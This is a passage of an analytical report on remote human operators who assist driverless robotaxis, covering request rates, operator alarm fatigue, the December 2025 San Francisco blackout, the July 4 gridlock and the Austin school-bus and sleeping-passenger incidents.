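The type of control also affects how many requests an operator receives. A Serve executive told Sherwood News that the company's robots "raise their hand" to get a second opinion from a supervisor, whereas Sherwood News describes rival Coco's robots as driven by remote operators with game controllers. Someone who drives a robot all the time may become tired or distracted but receives few help requests. Operators who wait for requests, or who watch several robots and respond to alerts, are more exposed to alarm fatigue.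 In 2025, Rest of World reported on one such group in Manila, who watch over robots in Japanese shops.

### Forty-three robotaxis per agent

Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis, was unusually open about its request rate. In November 2023 it said its cars received remote help about once every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Vogt, said they received help 2 to 4% of the time in complex city driving.

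Waymo does not publish its request rate, but it says it had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, although agents work from a shared pool and are not assigned particular cars. If all 3,000 cars had been on the road and had needed help as much of the time as Cruise's did, they would have kept between 60 and 120 people continuously busy. Waymo's 70 agents include the staff who deal with crashes, so its cars probably need help for a smaller share of the time than Cruise's did.

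Mileage gives a better idea of how many requests an agent might receive. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles and complete about 400,000 trips a week, or about 340 miles and 34 trips for every hour an agent works. The table shows what this would mean at three hypothetical request rates, if each request took 20 seconds.

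| One request every | Requests per agent per hour | Average gap between requests | Share of the agent's time spent on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 68 | 53 seconds | 38% |
| 50 miles | 6.8 | 9 minutes | 4% |
| 500 miles | 0.7 | 88 minutes | 0.4% |

At one request every 5 miles, close to Cruise's old rate, an agent would handle more than 500 requests in eight hours and still be free most of the time. That is more than four times the rate of audible alarms estimated from Drew and colleagues' figures for an intensive care nurse with two patients. At one request every 500 miles, requests would hardly be frequent enough to dull an agent's response, and the greater risk would be that the agent's attention had drifted after an hour and a half with nothing to do.

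Waymo's true rate is probably well below Cruise's. Waymo told Markey in its letter that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile. But it would be strange to keep 70 people on duty for work that filled 0.4% of their time, even allowing for busy hours and the crash specialists. Averages also hide surges, such as the one during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

Waymo's agents also handle requests that have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. If every trip ended with one such check, each agent would get 34 requests an hour from these checks alone. The checks are routine and may be easy to do well, but like driving questions, they could add to the volume of requests that dulls agents' attention.

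### Requests that the car settles first

Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. How much this matters for alarm fatigue depends on what the agent has seen by the time the car resolves the request.

Suppose cars send 100 requests and resolve 90 themselves. If those 90 disappear before anyone opens them, agents see only the ten that need an answer. If all 100 reach a screen first, agents start work on 90 that turn out not to need them. Waymo's letter does not separate the two cases. Since answers take only seconds on average, agents have probably started looking at many of the requests that the cars later resolve themselves.

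Agents who see many such requests learn that the car usually manages alone. This is true for most requests, but relying on it is dangerous when a car can't get out of trouble by itself.

Waymo may reduce that danger by sending collisions and other complex events to its Event Response Team, whose members are its most senior agents and all work in the United States. Alerts asking staff to confirm a collision should arrive in about a tenth of a second, and the car should pull over whether or not anyone confirms. If these agents receive few routine questions, such questions are less likely to dull their response to a crash. But if the software mistakes an emergency for a routine question, the request will go to an agent who may have spent the day answering routine questions. An agent can also respond promptly but wrongly, as happened when a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin.

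### Why the companies withheld their figures

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what proportion lead to human input that changes the vehicle's plan. He wanted to know how autonomous the vehicles really are, and his office argues that regulators and the public need the figures to judge the vehicles' safety. The figures would also have given a rough measure of how often operators receive requests and how many of those requests need them. All seven companies withheld the figures. Waymo called the data a trade secret that would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that its rate was changing constantly and that companies count sessions differently, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Nuro, which develops self-driving software,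 cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Aurora said only that the frequency "varies", and Tesla answered Markey's questions one by one but left this one out. Zoox explained when its vehicles ask for help but not how often.

May Mobility has a point about comparisons, because a company whose cars request help early, even when they could proceed safely, will report more requests than one whose cars wait until they are stuck. A public ranking by requests per mile could push companies to make their cars request help later, which might be less safe. That is a reason to publish definitions alongside the numbers, so readers can tell early requests from those made by stuck cars.

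Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its software performs, partly because the car resolves so many of them. That may be fair, but the number matters a great deal for the operators who answer them.

Motional, a robotaxi developer, told Markey that helping vehicles around unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now accounts for about 6%. Without totals, these percentages don't show whether interactions became less frequent, or by how much. If the number of other interactions hasn't changed since 2022, the total has fallen by about 89%. But if the total hasn't changed, other interactions have risen from 10 to 94 out of every 100. Motional presents the change as progress, which makes a fall in the total more likely.

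Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has since asked the American road safety regulator to investigate the companies' use of remote staff and is working on legislation.

### Shifts, breaks and tiredness

The companies were more willing to describe working hours. Four of them gave Markey enough detail to compare.

| Company | Typical shift | Breaks | Other measures against fatigue |
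|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and further breaks away from the desk | Fatigue training, special time off, protected reporting |
| May Mobility | Daytime, with 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Questionnaire and manager's assessment before each shift |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Software that detects inattention |
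| Waymo | About nine hours from start to finish, including nights | Agents can log out when tired, and software reassigns their tasks | Programme that assesses cognitive overload and mental health |

Zoox said that its operators take regular breaks and that supervisors monitor their performance, and Nuro described a fatigue programme, but neither gave operators' working hours. Motional's letter covered training and sobriety but not shift lengths.

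Shift length is a poor guide to how many requests an operator receives. If requests arrived at the same hourly rate at both companies, an Aurora specialist would receive at least one and a half times as many per shift as a May Mobility operator. But the rates certainly differ, because a truck on a Texas freeway and a shuttle in a town centre meet different problems. A 12-hour night could also be very quiet.

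Most of these measures are meant to prevent ordinary tiredness, not alarm fatigue. An operator late in a night shift may respond slowly even if every request was necessary, and a ten-minute break should help. A break won't help a well-rested operator who ignores a request because the last 30 came to nothing, since the reasons for doubting the robots remain. Waymo's check for cognitive overload comes closest to addressing alarm fatigue, but none of the seven letters describes a test of whether operators respond differently after many needless requests.

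Some performance measures could hide the effect. Tesla audits a random selection of cases to see whether operators took the correct action. Most of these cases will be ordinary requests, for which a habitual answer is usually correct. An operator could pass every audit and still be slow to notice an unusual request.

### The figures that would settle it

To measure alarm fatigue, a company would first have to count every request that appears on an operator's screen, including those the robot settles before the operator replies. It would also need to classify each one as false, real but trivial, or needing action. Reviewers should do this from video and vehicle data without seeing how the operator responded. Otherwise, a slow response could make a request look unimportant, as may have happened with alarms in the hospital studies.

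The company would also need the three times described earlier: when the robot asked, when the request reached a screen, and when the operator first acted. Motional already measures how long its staff take to connect to a request and resolve it. Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens its assistance software, so that recording alone would miss any earlier delay, which is where reluctance to answer would show.

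With those records, analysts could study robot operators as Bonafide and colleagues studied nurses, by comparing their responses when they had received few or many needless requests in the previous two hours. They would have to compare the same operator at similar points in a shift and with similar queues, to avoid mistaking tiredness or overload for distrust. Much of the data probably exists already. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day, and May Mobility records its operators' screens and keeps a database of their interactions with vehicles.

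Real emergencies would still be scarce. If one request in 1,000 were an emergency and an operator answered 50 requests a shift, they would see one emergency every 20 shifts, or about a dozen a year. That is too few to judge one operator, but a team of 70 would see roughly 800 a year, which could be enough to judge the team as a whole. A company with a smaller team or rarer emergencies would have to add simulated emergencies to the queue.

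## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco led Waymo's cars to send more requests for help than its remote staff could answer promptly. Cars waiting for an answer blocked junctions, buses and emergency crews. This is the best-documented case of many robots requesting help at once. Waymo, the city and the press have since published a lot about the stops and the telephone calls, but almost nothing about how individual operators behaved.

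### From the first dark signals to the suspension of service

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that some signals had failed as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours.

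The cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes they also requested confirmation from a remote agent that they could proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout began, describes this step as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had been effective in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

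Waymo's cars normally keep trying to solve a problem themselves, but a car that had requested confirmation at a dark traffic signal waited for the answer. A question that an agent might answer at a glance could therefore delay the car and the traffic behind it.

At about 5 pm, around nightfall, confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo staff later told city supervisors that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. They also said the company had let trips in progress continue because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Those cars, and the empty ones returning to their depots, still had to drive through the city without working traffic signals.

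Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. He called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

### Stops and cars

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that a Waymo representative refused to give figures on the stalled cars at a regulatory conference in January, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

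Some accounts mistake the number of these stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled ones. Neither can be right, because Waymo's filing lists only 829 cars that operated in the area at any time during those 11 hours. These cars averaged 1.9 long stops each, so if some never stopped, the rest averaged more.

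The figure of 1,593 stops also doesn't measure how many cars were stuck at dark signals. The regulator counts a stop if the car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its total may include cars held up by congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. It says only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed the help it got, so some of the stops may have been trivial.

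More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This figure doesn't account for how long each stop lasted, so a car that moves off after 40 minutes counts the same as one that moves off after two. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. For the remaining stops, someone had to collect the car. Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 such retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks, while SFCTA gives the number as at least 63. According to Waymo's filing, its retrievals include cars already parked out of the way.

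### Ambulances, fire crews and a telephone on hold

The fullest account of the harm is the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments. It describes three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department.

The first incident came at about 2:20 pm, when firefighters reached the burning substation and had to move a Waymo car so that other units could get in. The surge in confirmation requests began more than two hours later, so it can't have caused this incident.

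The other two happened during the surge. An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 pm and called again at 5:55 pm to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. At 5:32 pm the city sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car completely blocked Grant Avenue and stopped another unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that by then Mayor Daniel Lurie had himself texted the news to Waymo's co-chief executive.

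Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, since 911 received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785.

SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven were about Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. SFMTA believes its records are an undercount because city staff were busy with the emergency. First responders recorded at least four incidents in which they had moved driverless cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two. The agency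 also says it is hard to separate the disruption caused by stranded cars from that caused by the outage itself.

According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests slowed both its hotline and its answers to its cars. The surge may only partly explain the slow hotline. SFMTA records that in an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, spent 38 minutes on the calls and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

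### How the queue outgrows the staff

A queue can grow quickly even when every operator is working flat out. Suppose 70 agents are on duty, which is Waymo's usual number, and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they clear 140 requests a minute. If requests arrive at 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute:

requests waiting = (arrivals per minute − requests cleared per minute) × minutes elapsed

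wait for a new request = requests waiting / requests cleared per minute

After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 600 ÷ 140 minutes, or about 4 minutes 17 seconds. If the agents take requests in order of arrival, an emergency request waits as long as a question about a dark signal.

Two-minute stops appear much sooner. After three and a half minutes, 210 requests are waiting, and a new request spends 90 seconds in the queue before an agent answers it in the usual 30 seconds. From then on, every car that asks for confirmation makes a two-minute stop.

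The backlog also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fall to 100 a minute after the tenth minute, the agents shorten the queue by only 40 requests a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it. Such a queue would help explain why trouble on the streets continued after Waymo had stopped taking new riders.

Handling emergencies separately changes the result for the few requests that matter most. Suppose 2 of the 200 requests each minute are emergencies and take no longer to handle than the others. The company could answer emergencies first, or it could reserve five agents for them.

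| Arrangement after ten minutes | Ordinary requests waiting | Wait for a new ordinary request | Wait for a new emergency request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One queue, in order of arrival | 594 | 4 min 17 s | 4 min 17 s |
| Emergencies go first | 600 | 4 min 21 s | Under 1 second |
| Five agents handle only emergencies | 680 | 5 min 14 s | Usually none |

Letting emergencies go first delays each ordinary car by about four seconds. With 70 agents working, one of them finishes a request about every 0.4 seconds and can take the emergency next. Reserving five agents for emergencies delays ordinary cars by nearly a minute, because the reserved agents are idle most of the time. However, those five will not have spent the past hour confirming dark signals when an emergency reaches them.

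The sorting doesn't have to be very accurate. If the software flags 95% of emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary requests, the fast lane receives about 12 requests a minute, about ten of them false alarms. The 70 agents can easily answer those 12 first. But emergencies the software misses still wait more than four minutes.

Those missed emergencies could have been the important ones in San Francisco. Waymo already sends collisions to a separate team, but a car waiting at a dark junction may send the same question whether the road behind it is empty or an ambulance is stuck there. On Grant Avenue, the firefighters and the dispatcher on hold were the ones who knew the request was urgent. An emergency queue would have helped them only if someone had answered the phone and moved that car's request to the front.

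The example shows how a queue grows, but requests probably arrived more slowly in reality. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request, all between 5 pm and 7 pm, the agents would have received about 58 a minute. Seventy agents taking 30 seconds per request could have kept up. So some agents must have been unavailable or busy with other cities, or the requests took longer than 30 seconds, or the cars asked repeatedly and about other things, such as the gridlock. An agent could easily need a minute or more to judge from camera pictures whether a car can safely enter a crowded junction at night.

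### Overload or fatigue

Overload from low-value requests best explains the slow answers that evening. Waymo reports that its cars handled dark signals without notable problems during the first hours, and that answers slowed when requests increased. If agents had stopped caring about these requests, some answers should have been slow even while the queue was short. Distrust is an especially poor explanation, because the requests about dark signals were accurate.

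Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, which has an interest in how people explain the event. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, set out several possible explanations soon after the blackout. The power failure may have cut the wireless link between cars and agents. The agents may have given advice that the cars' software then rejected. Or Waymo may have lacked a good system for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests once they exceeded its capacity.

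Waymo's later filing describes late answers rather than missing ones, which fits poorly with a complete loss of communications. The cars may have rejected agents' advice, but nobody has published evidence of this. Poor queue management could have occurred alongside overload and made it worse. Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three cars are waiting in line at a junction and an agent answers the third one first, none of them can move. A system that treated each car's request as independent could use much of its agents' time on such answers, and delays could grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

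None of this rules out fatigue as a smaller contributor. An agent who has answered "go ahead" at 80 dark signals in a row may well look less carefully at the next one, and may approve it in three seconds without noticing a cyclist in the junction. That mistake could look like good performance in a log of response times. If fatigue instead slowed agents down, the overload would hide it.

Waymo probably has the data to check for fatigue. That evening, some agents would have been handling dark-signal requests for an hour when others had just started. Analysts could compare the two groups during the same minutes, when they faced the same queue. Slower or less accurate answers from the agents who had handled more requests would point to fatigue. Analysts could also check whether agents more often misjudged unusual requests, such as those at junctions that were not safe to enter, after a long run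 of routine ones.

Waymo's filing also omits how often agents told cars at dark signals to stay where they were. That figure would show how useful the confirmation step was. If agents refused once in 5,000 requests, the step was close to useless as a check on ordinary crossings. If they refused once in 50, it was preventing dangerous moves, and the company had too few agents to do it.

### Fewer requests, more staff and a 30-second rule

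Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request help. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context they lacked in December. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said that cars meeting dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the worked example, removing 30% of the requests would bring arrivals down to the 140 a minute that the agents can clear. Without that reduction, the company would need 100 agents instead of 70 to keep up.

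William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in an account carried by Mass Transit that the jams could have been avoided if the cars had been free to proceed without the extra check. The risk is that the company would be removing a human check when traffic is most disorderly. Whether the change is worth that risk depends on how often operators refuse the cars' requests, although a confirmation that arrives after several minutes also causes problems.

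Waymo has also added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals surge. This could matter as much as the change to the cars' software, because the backlog grows until someone acts. In the example, stopping the surge after three minutes would leave 180 requests waiting instead of 600. The alert would not help with a surge that had another cause, unless Waymo has similar alerts for other kinds of request.

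Waymo said less about staff. Jain told the supervisors that the company forecasts demand and can add agents when needed. But KQED reports that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, could not say how many people it had added for surges. According to SFCTA, Waymo has given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a triage-type system for ranking operational problems, but would not say when it would be able to respond faster.

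Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has required driverless car companies to staff an emergency telephone line for first responders, with a human operator answering within 30 seconds (Counsel Stack, *California § 38751*, 2024). The operator must know the situation of all the company's driverless cars on public roads and be able to immobilise a car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. An official beside a car must be able to reach an operator just as quickly through a voice device on the vehicle. Officials can also declare an area off limits by message, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The state will not renew a permit unless the company certifies that it meets the requirements for the telephone line, the voice device and access to the manual override.

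In effect, the law gives priority to people who call about a car. It sets no time limit for answering the cars' own requests, so a company could answer every call in 20 seconds while hundreds of its cars waited four minutes at dark signals. It also doesn't limit how long the company may take to move a car after answering a call. On Grant Avenue, a prompt answer would have saved the dispatcher at least ten minutes on hold, but the fire crew still couldn't have passed until the car moved.

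Several supervisors left the March hearing unconvinced. Bilal Mahmood, who had called it, contrasted the law's 30 seconds with the 53-minute call and questioned Waymo's reliance on agents in the Philippines. Jain replied that their location had made no difference in December. He is probably right, since the signal delay from abroad is a fraction of a second and the cars waited for minutes. The number of free agents matters far more than their location. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for daily operations but not for a disaster. City departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software, but Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing.

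Waymo had already told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety issue that the current rule-making needed to address. SFMTA asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and for exercises in which companies and city agencies test those plans together. Exercises would be better evidence than plans, because Waymo's confirmation step had coped with smaller outages and its weakness became obvious only in a large one.

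### The Fourth of July breakdown

Three days after the 30-second rule took effect, Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco again. More than 100,000 people had come to see fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of the cars stranded in and around the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. In a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), the mayor complained that the cars had struggled with the crowds even before the fireworks began and were stuck in traffic lanes by the end of the show.

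The July 4th traffic problems resembled those in December, but nobody has shown that the cause was the same. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, according to Gazetteer SF, unplanned road closures. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo confirmed that some cars had run out of battery and needed towing, but not how many. Remote agents can't help a car with a flat battery, however quickly they answer. Uber, a competitor, told the city's Board of Supervisors that Waymo cars had obstructed a few key roads in an area with few ways in or out. Rafael Mandelman, the board's president, considered stalled Waymos only one of several causes of the night's trouble.

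Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Only the second problem is overload. If the network failed, the requests may never have reached the assistants, who could have been idle, and adding staff would not have helped those cars.

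Mayor Lurie's letter also described a failure that had little to do with the queue. He cited reports that the manual overrides, which let police and firefighters move a car themselves, "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). Overrides are the fallback when no remote operator can help, and AB 1777 requires companies to give police and firefighters access to them.

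Overload may still have contributed in July, because many cars were in trouble at once and Waymo has a limited number of agents. Mahmood has sent the company a letter of inquiry about the breakdown. To settle the question, Waymo would have to disclose how many requests its cars sent that night, how many reached an agent and how long those requests waited.

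## Austin, where an operator gave a wrong answer and sleeping passengers led to 911 calls

About three weeks after the San Francisco blackout, when cars waited minutes for answers, a Waymo agent in Austin, Texas, gave a wrong answer to a car's question while a school bus was still loading children nearby. Austin has also recorded dozens of 911 calls from remote staff who could not wake a sleeping passenger. The staff were following a cautious rule, but ambulance and fire crews had to deal with the false alarms.

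### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The main public source on the bus incident is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot require them.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side. The road has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals.

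An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before anyone replied, a fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

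The board gives no times for the question or the answer, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how quickly the agent replied. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing traffic prompted the car to ask, but the board gives only the order of events.

The NTSB found that the agent gave a wrong answer but has not determined a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the board did. The investigation was still open in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

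Waymo's software had already made similar mistakes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove off before the bus had turned off its signals. Waymo said it had finished updating the cars in November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that a year later the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny.

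The safety board is also looking at other cases, including one on 25 March that Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes. So far, the board has described an agent's role only in the January case. The agent's mistake therefore explains at most one incident, and the car might have driven on too early in that case even without the mistake.

### Why the agent may have said "No"

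No published evidence shows that fatigue caused the operator's wrong answer. Fatigue is one of several possible explanations, and the known facts fit some better than others.

People tend to answer a yes-or-no question quickly and out of habit when one answer is nearly always right. Suppose agents receive 1,000 questions like this one, and only 20 concern a bus with active signals. An agent who always replied "No" would be right 98% of the time. But if the cars send the question mostly when a bus is loading, agents would be in the habit of answering "Yes", and the January error would need another cause. Waymo could settle the point by publishing how often the correct answer is "No".

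It would also help to know when the agent's shift began. It was 8:55 am in Michigan, so the agent may have just started work or been finishing a night of routine requests.

The other drivers may have misled the agent. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, and since most drivers stop for a school bus when its signals are on, moving traffic is some evidence that they are off. A well-rested agent could make this mistake on the first request of the day.

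The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, even though the morning was clear and the stop arms were on the side nearer the Waymo car. Traffic in the lane between the two vehicles could have briefly hidden the arms. A flashing light is also dark for part of each cycle, so a still or jerky picture could make it look switched off. Waymo's agents can rewind the video, but an agent who feels sure of the answer has little reason to do so.

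The wording of the car's message may also have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either. The meaning of "this" also depended on what the screen showed. If the agent thought it meant one of the passing cars, the answer was correct for that car, and the agent had misunderstood which vehicle the question was about. The board quotes the message but does not describe the screen.

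A slow connection is the least likely cause. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether one had given the agent outdated information. The car had already stopped for the bus when it requested help, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove on, so the usual delay of a fraction of a second should have made no difference. A frozen picture could have misled the agent, but nobody has reported one.

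Markey's office also asked whether the agent held a US driving licence. This question applies mainly to Waymo's overseas staff, who need only a local licence. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), half of the company's remote assistants work in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines. The agent who made this mistake was in Michigan, so the incident is not evidence against using overseas staff, but a single error also doesn't show that the two groups are equally accurate.

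The senator's report points out that all seven companies had assured Markey their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, yet this one followed it. That safeguard is probably weakest for questions of this kind. A car can reject a suggested path that runs into a cyclist because it has detected the cyclist. But when it asks whether a bus's signals are active, its own software is uncertain, so it has little basis for overruling the reply.

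Waymo or the safety board could test several of these explanations by showing the original recording, with the same question, to agents who have just started a shift and to others who have spent hours answering routine questions. If the fresh agents often said "No" too, the view, the traffic or the wording would be the likelier cause. If mainly the second group got it wrong, that would suggest fatigue, though it wouldn't prove that the agent in Austin was fatigued.

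### When a late answer is the safer one

At a dark traffic signal in San Francisco, a car that waited for an answer blocked everyone behind it. On East Oltorf Street, waiting was what the law required. The effect of each reply depends on what the bus is doing:

| Agent's reply | Bus signals active | Bus signals off |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Car waits, as the law requires | Car blocks its lane needlessly |
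| "No" | Car passes a bus while children are boarding | Car drives on correctly |
| No reply yet | Car should keep waiting | Car blocks its lane until the reply arrives |

Only one of these outcomes puts a child in danger, and it results from a wrong answer. If every agent had been busy that morning, the car might well have stayed where it was until the bus left, though the recalled software could have made it set off too early anyway. The prompt "No" removed whatever protection the car's pause was giving.

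Most research on alarm fatigue measures whether people respond and how long they take. By that standard, the agent in Novi performed well, and a company that judged its staff mainly on speed might record the exchange as a success because the request was closed and the car moved off. Cry-wolf experiments have also measured accuracy, but a company running a robot fleet has no list of correct answers to check against, so it must pay someone to review the video.

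Only a wrong "No" creates this danger, so companies could accept a single "Yes" but require a second agent to confirm a "No" before the car passes a bus. If each agent wrongly said "No" at 1 in 100 loading buses, and their errors were independent, both would do so at 1 in 10,000. Their errors would not be fully independent, because the second agent would see the same passing cars and might misread the same question. The extra check would also add requests to the queue, although only for buses.

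The same month, an agent in Novi correctly handled a clearer emergency. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, the agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries. A collision is hard to mistake for a routine request. The question about the bus was also an emergency request, because a wrong answer could have injured a child, but it was worded like a request to label a picture.

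### Passengers who do not wake up

Remote staff also deal with the people inside the cars. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on the way home from a party in Los Angeles. A remote assistant spoke to him repeatedly through the car's speakers, got no response and called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended, and he was fine.

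A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger awake, but remote staff can only talk to the passenger and look through the interior cameras. If they still cannot tell whether the passenger is all right, company rules often require them to call 911. In Austin, dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack if the caller cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing.

Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service. About 3% of such calls end with the passenger going to hospital. Responders call the rest "sleepers". Before Waymo's service began in Austin, three San Francisco agencies complained to their state regulator about three such calls from Cruise in a couple of months, according to Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of*.

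Calling these alarms false is slightly unfair to the remote staff. The passenger was unresponsive and somebody had to open the door, but most cases involved no medical emergency. Hospital transport is also an imperfect measure of emergencies, because a crew might treat someone at the roadside, or a sick passenger might refuse to go.

The rule makes sense for the assistant applying it. Calling 911 follows the rule and lets the assistant return to other work, but an assistant who wrongly decides that a passenger is only asleep may let someone die. If 3 calls in 100 are real, calling is worthwhile when the harm that a prompt crew prevents in a real case is more than about 32 times the harm done by a needless visit (97 ÷ 3). A passenger whose heart has stopped could die without help, which easily meets that threshold. But the company does not bear most of the burden of needless visits, so it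 would have reason to keep calling even if only 1 call in 1,000 were real.

About 3% of the alarms that fire and ambulance crews then receive are correct, close to the 3.7% precision of the urgent flag in the imaginary fleet. The assistant has already checked on the passenger but can't touch them, so a crew that might be needed elsewhere has to finish the check. Patterson told council members in April 2026 that most of these passengers need no further medical treatment and that the calls are "very resource-heavy".

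No study has measured whether these calls make crews slower or less careful. Austin had about one every three days, spread over the whole city, which is far too few for the number of calls alone to make crews less alert. Distrust is a more plausible cause, because a firefighter who has woken ten healthy passengers may reasonably expect the eleventh to be healthy too. Patterson's remarks suggest that the service reasons the same way and would prefer to send a smaller response to each call. That is sensible planning if the service does it openly and has a rule for when to send less. It would be more dangerous if individual crews began responding more slowly without telling anyone.

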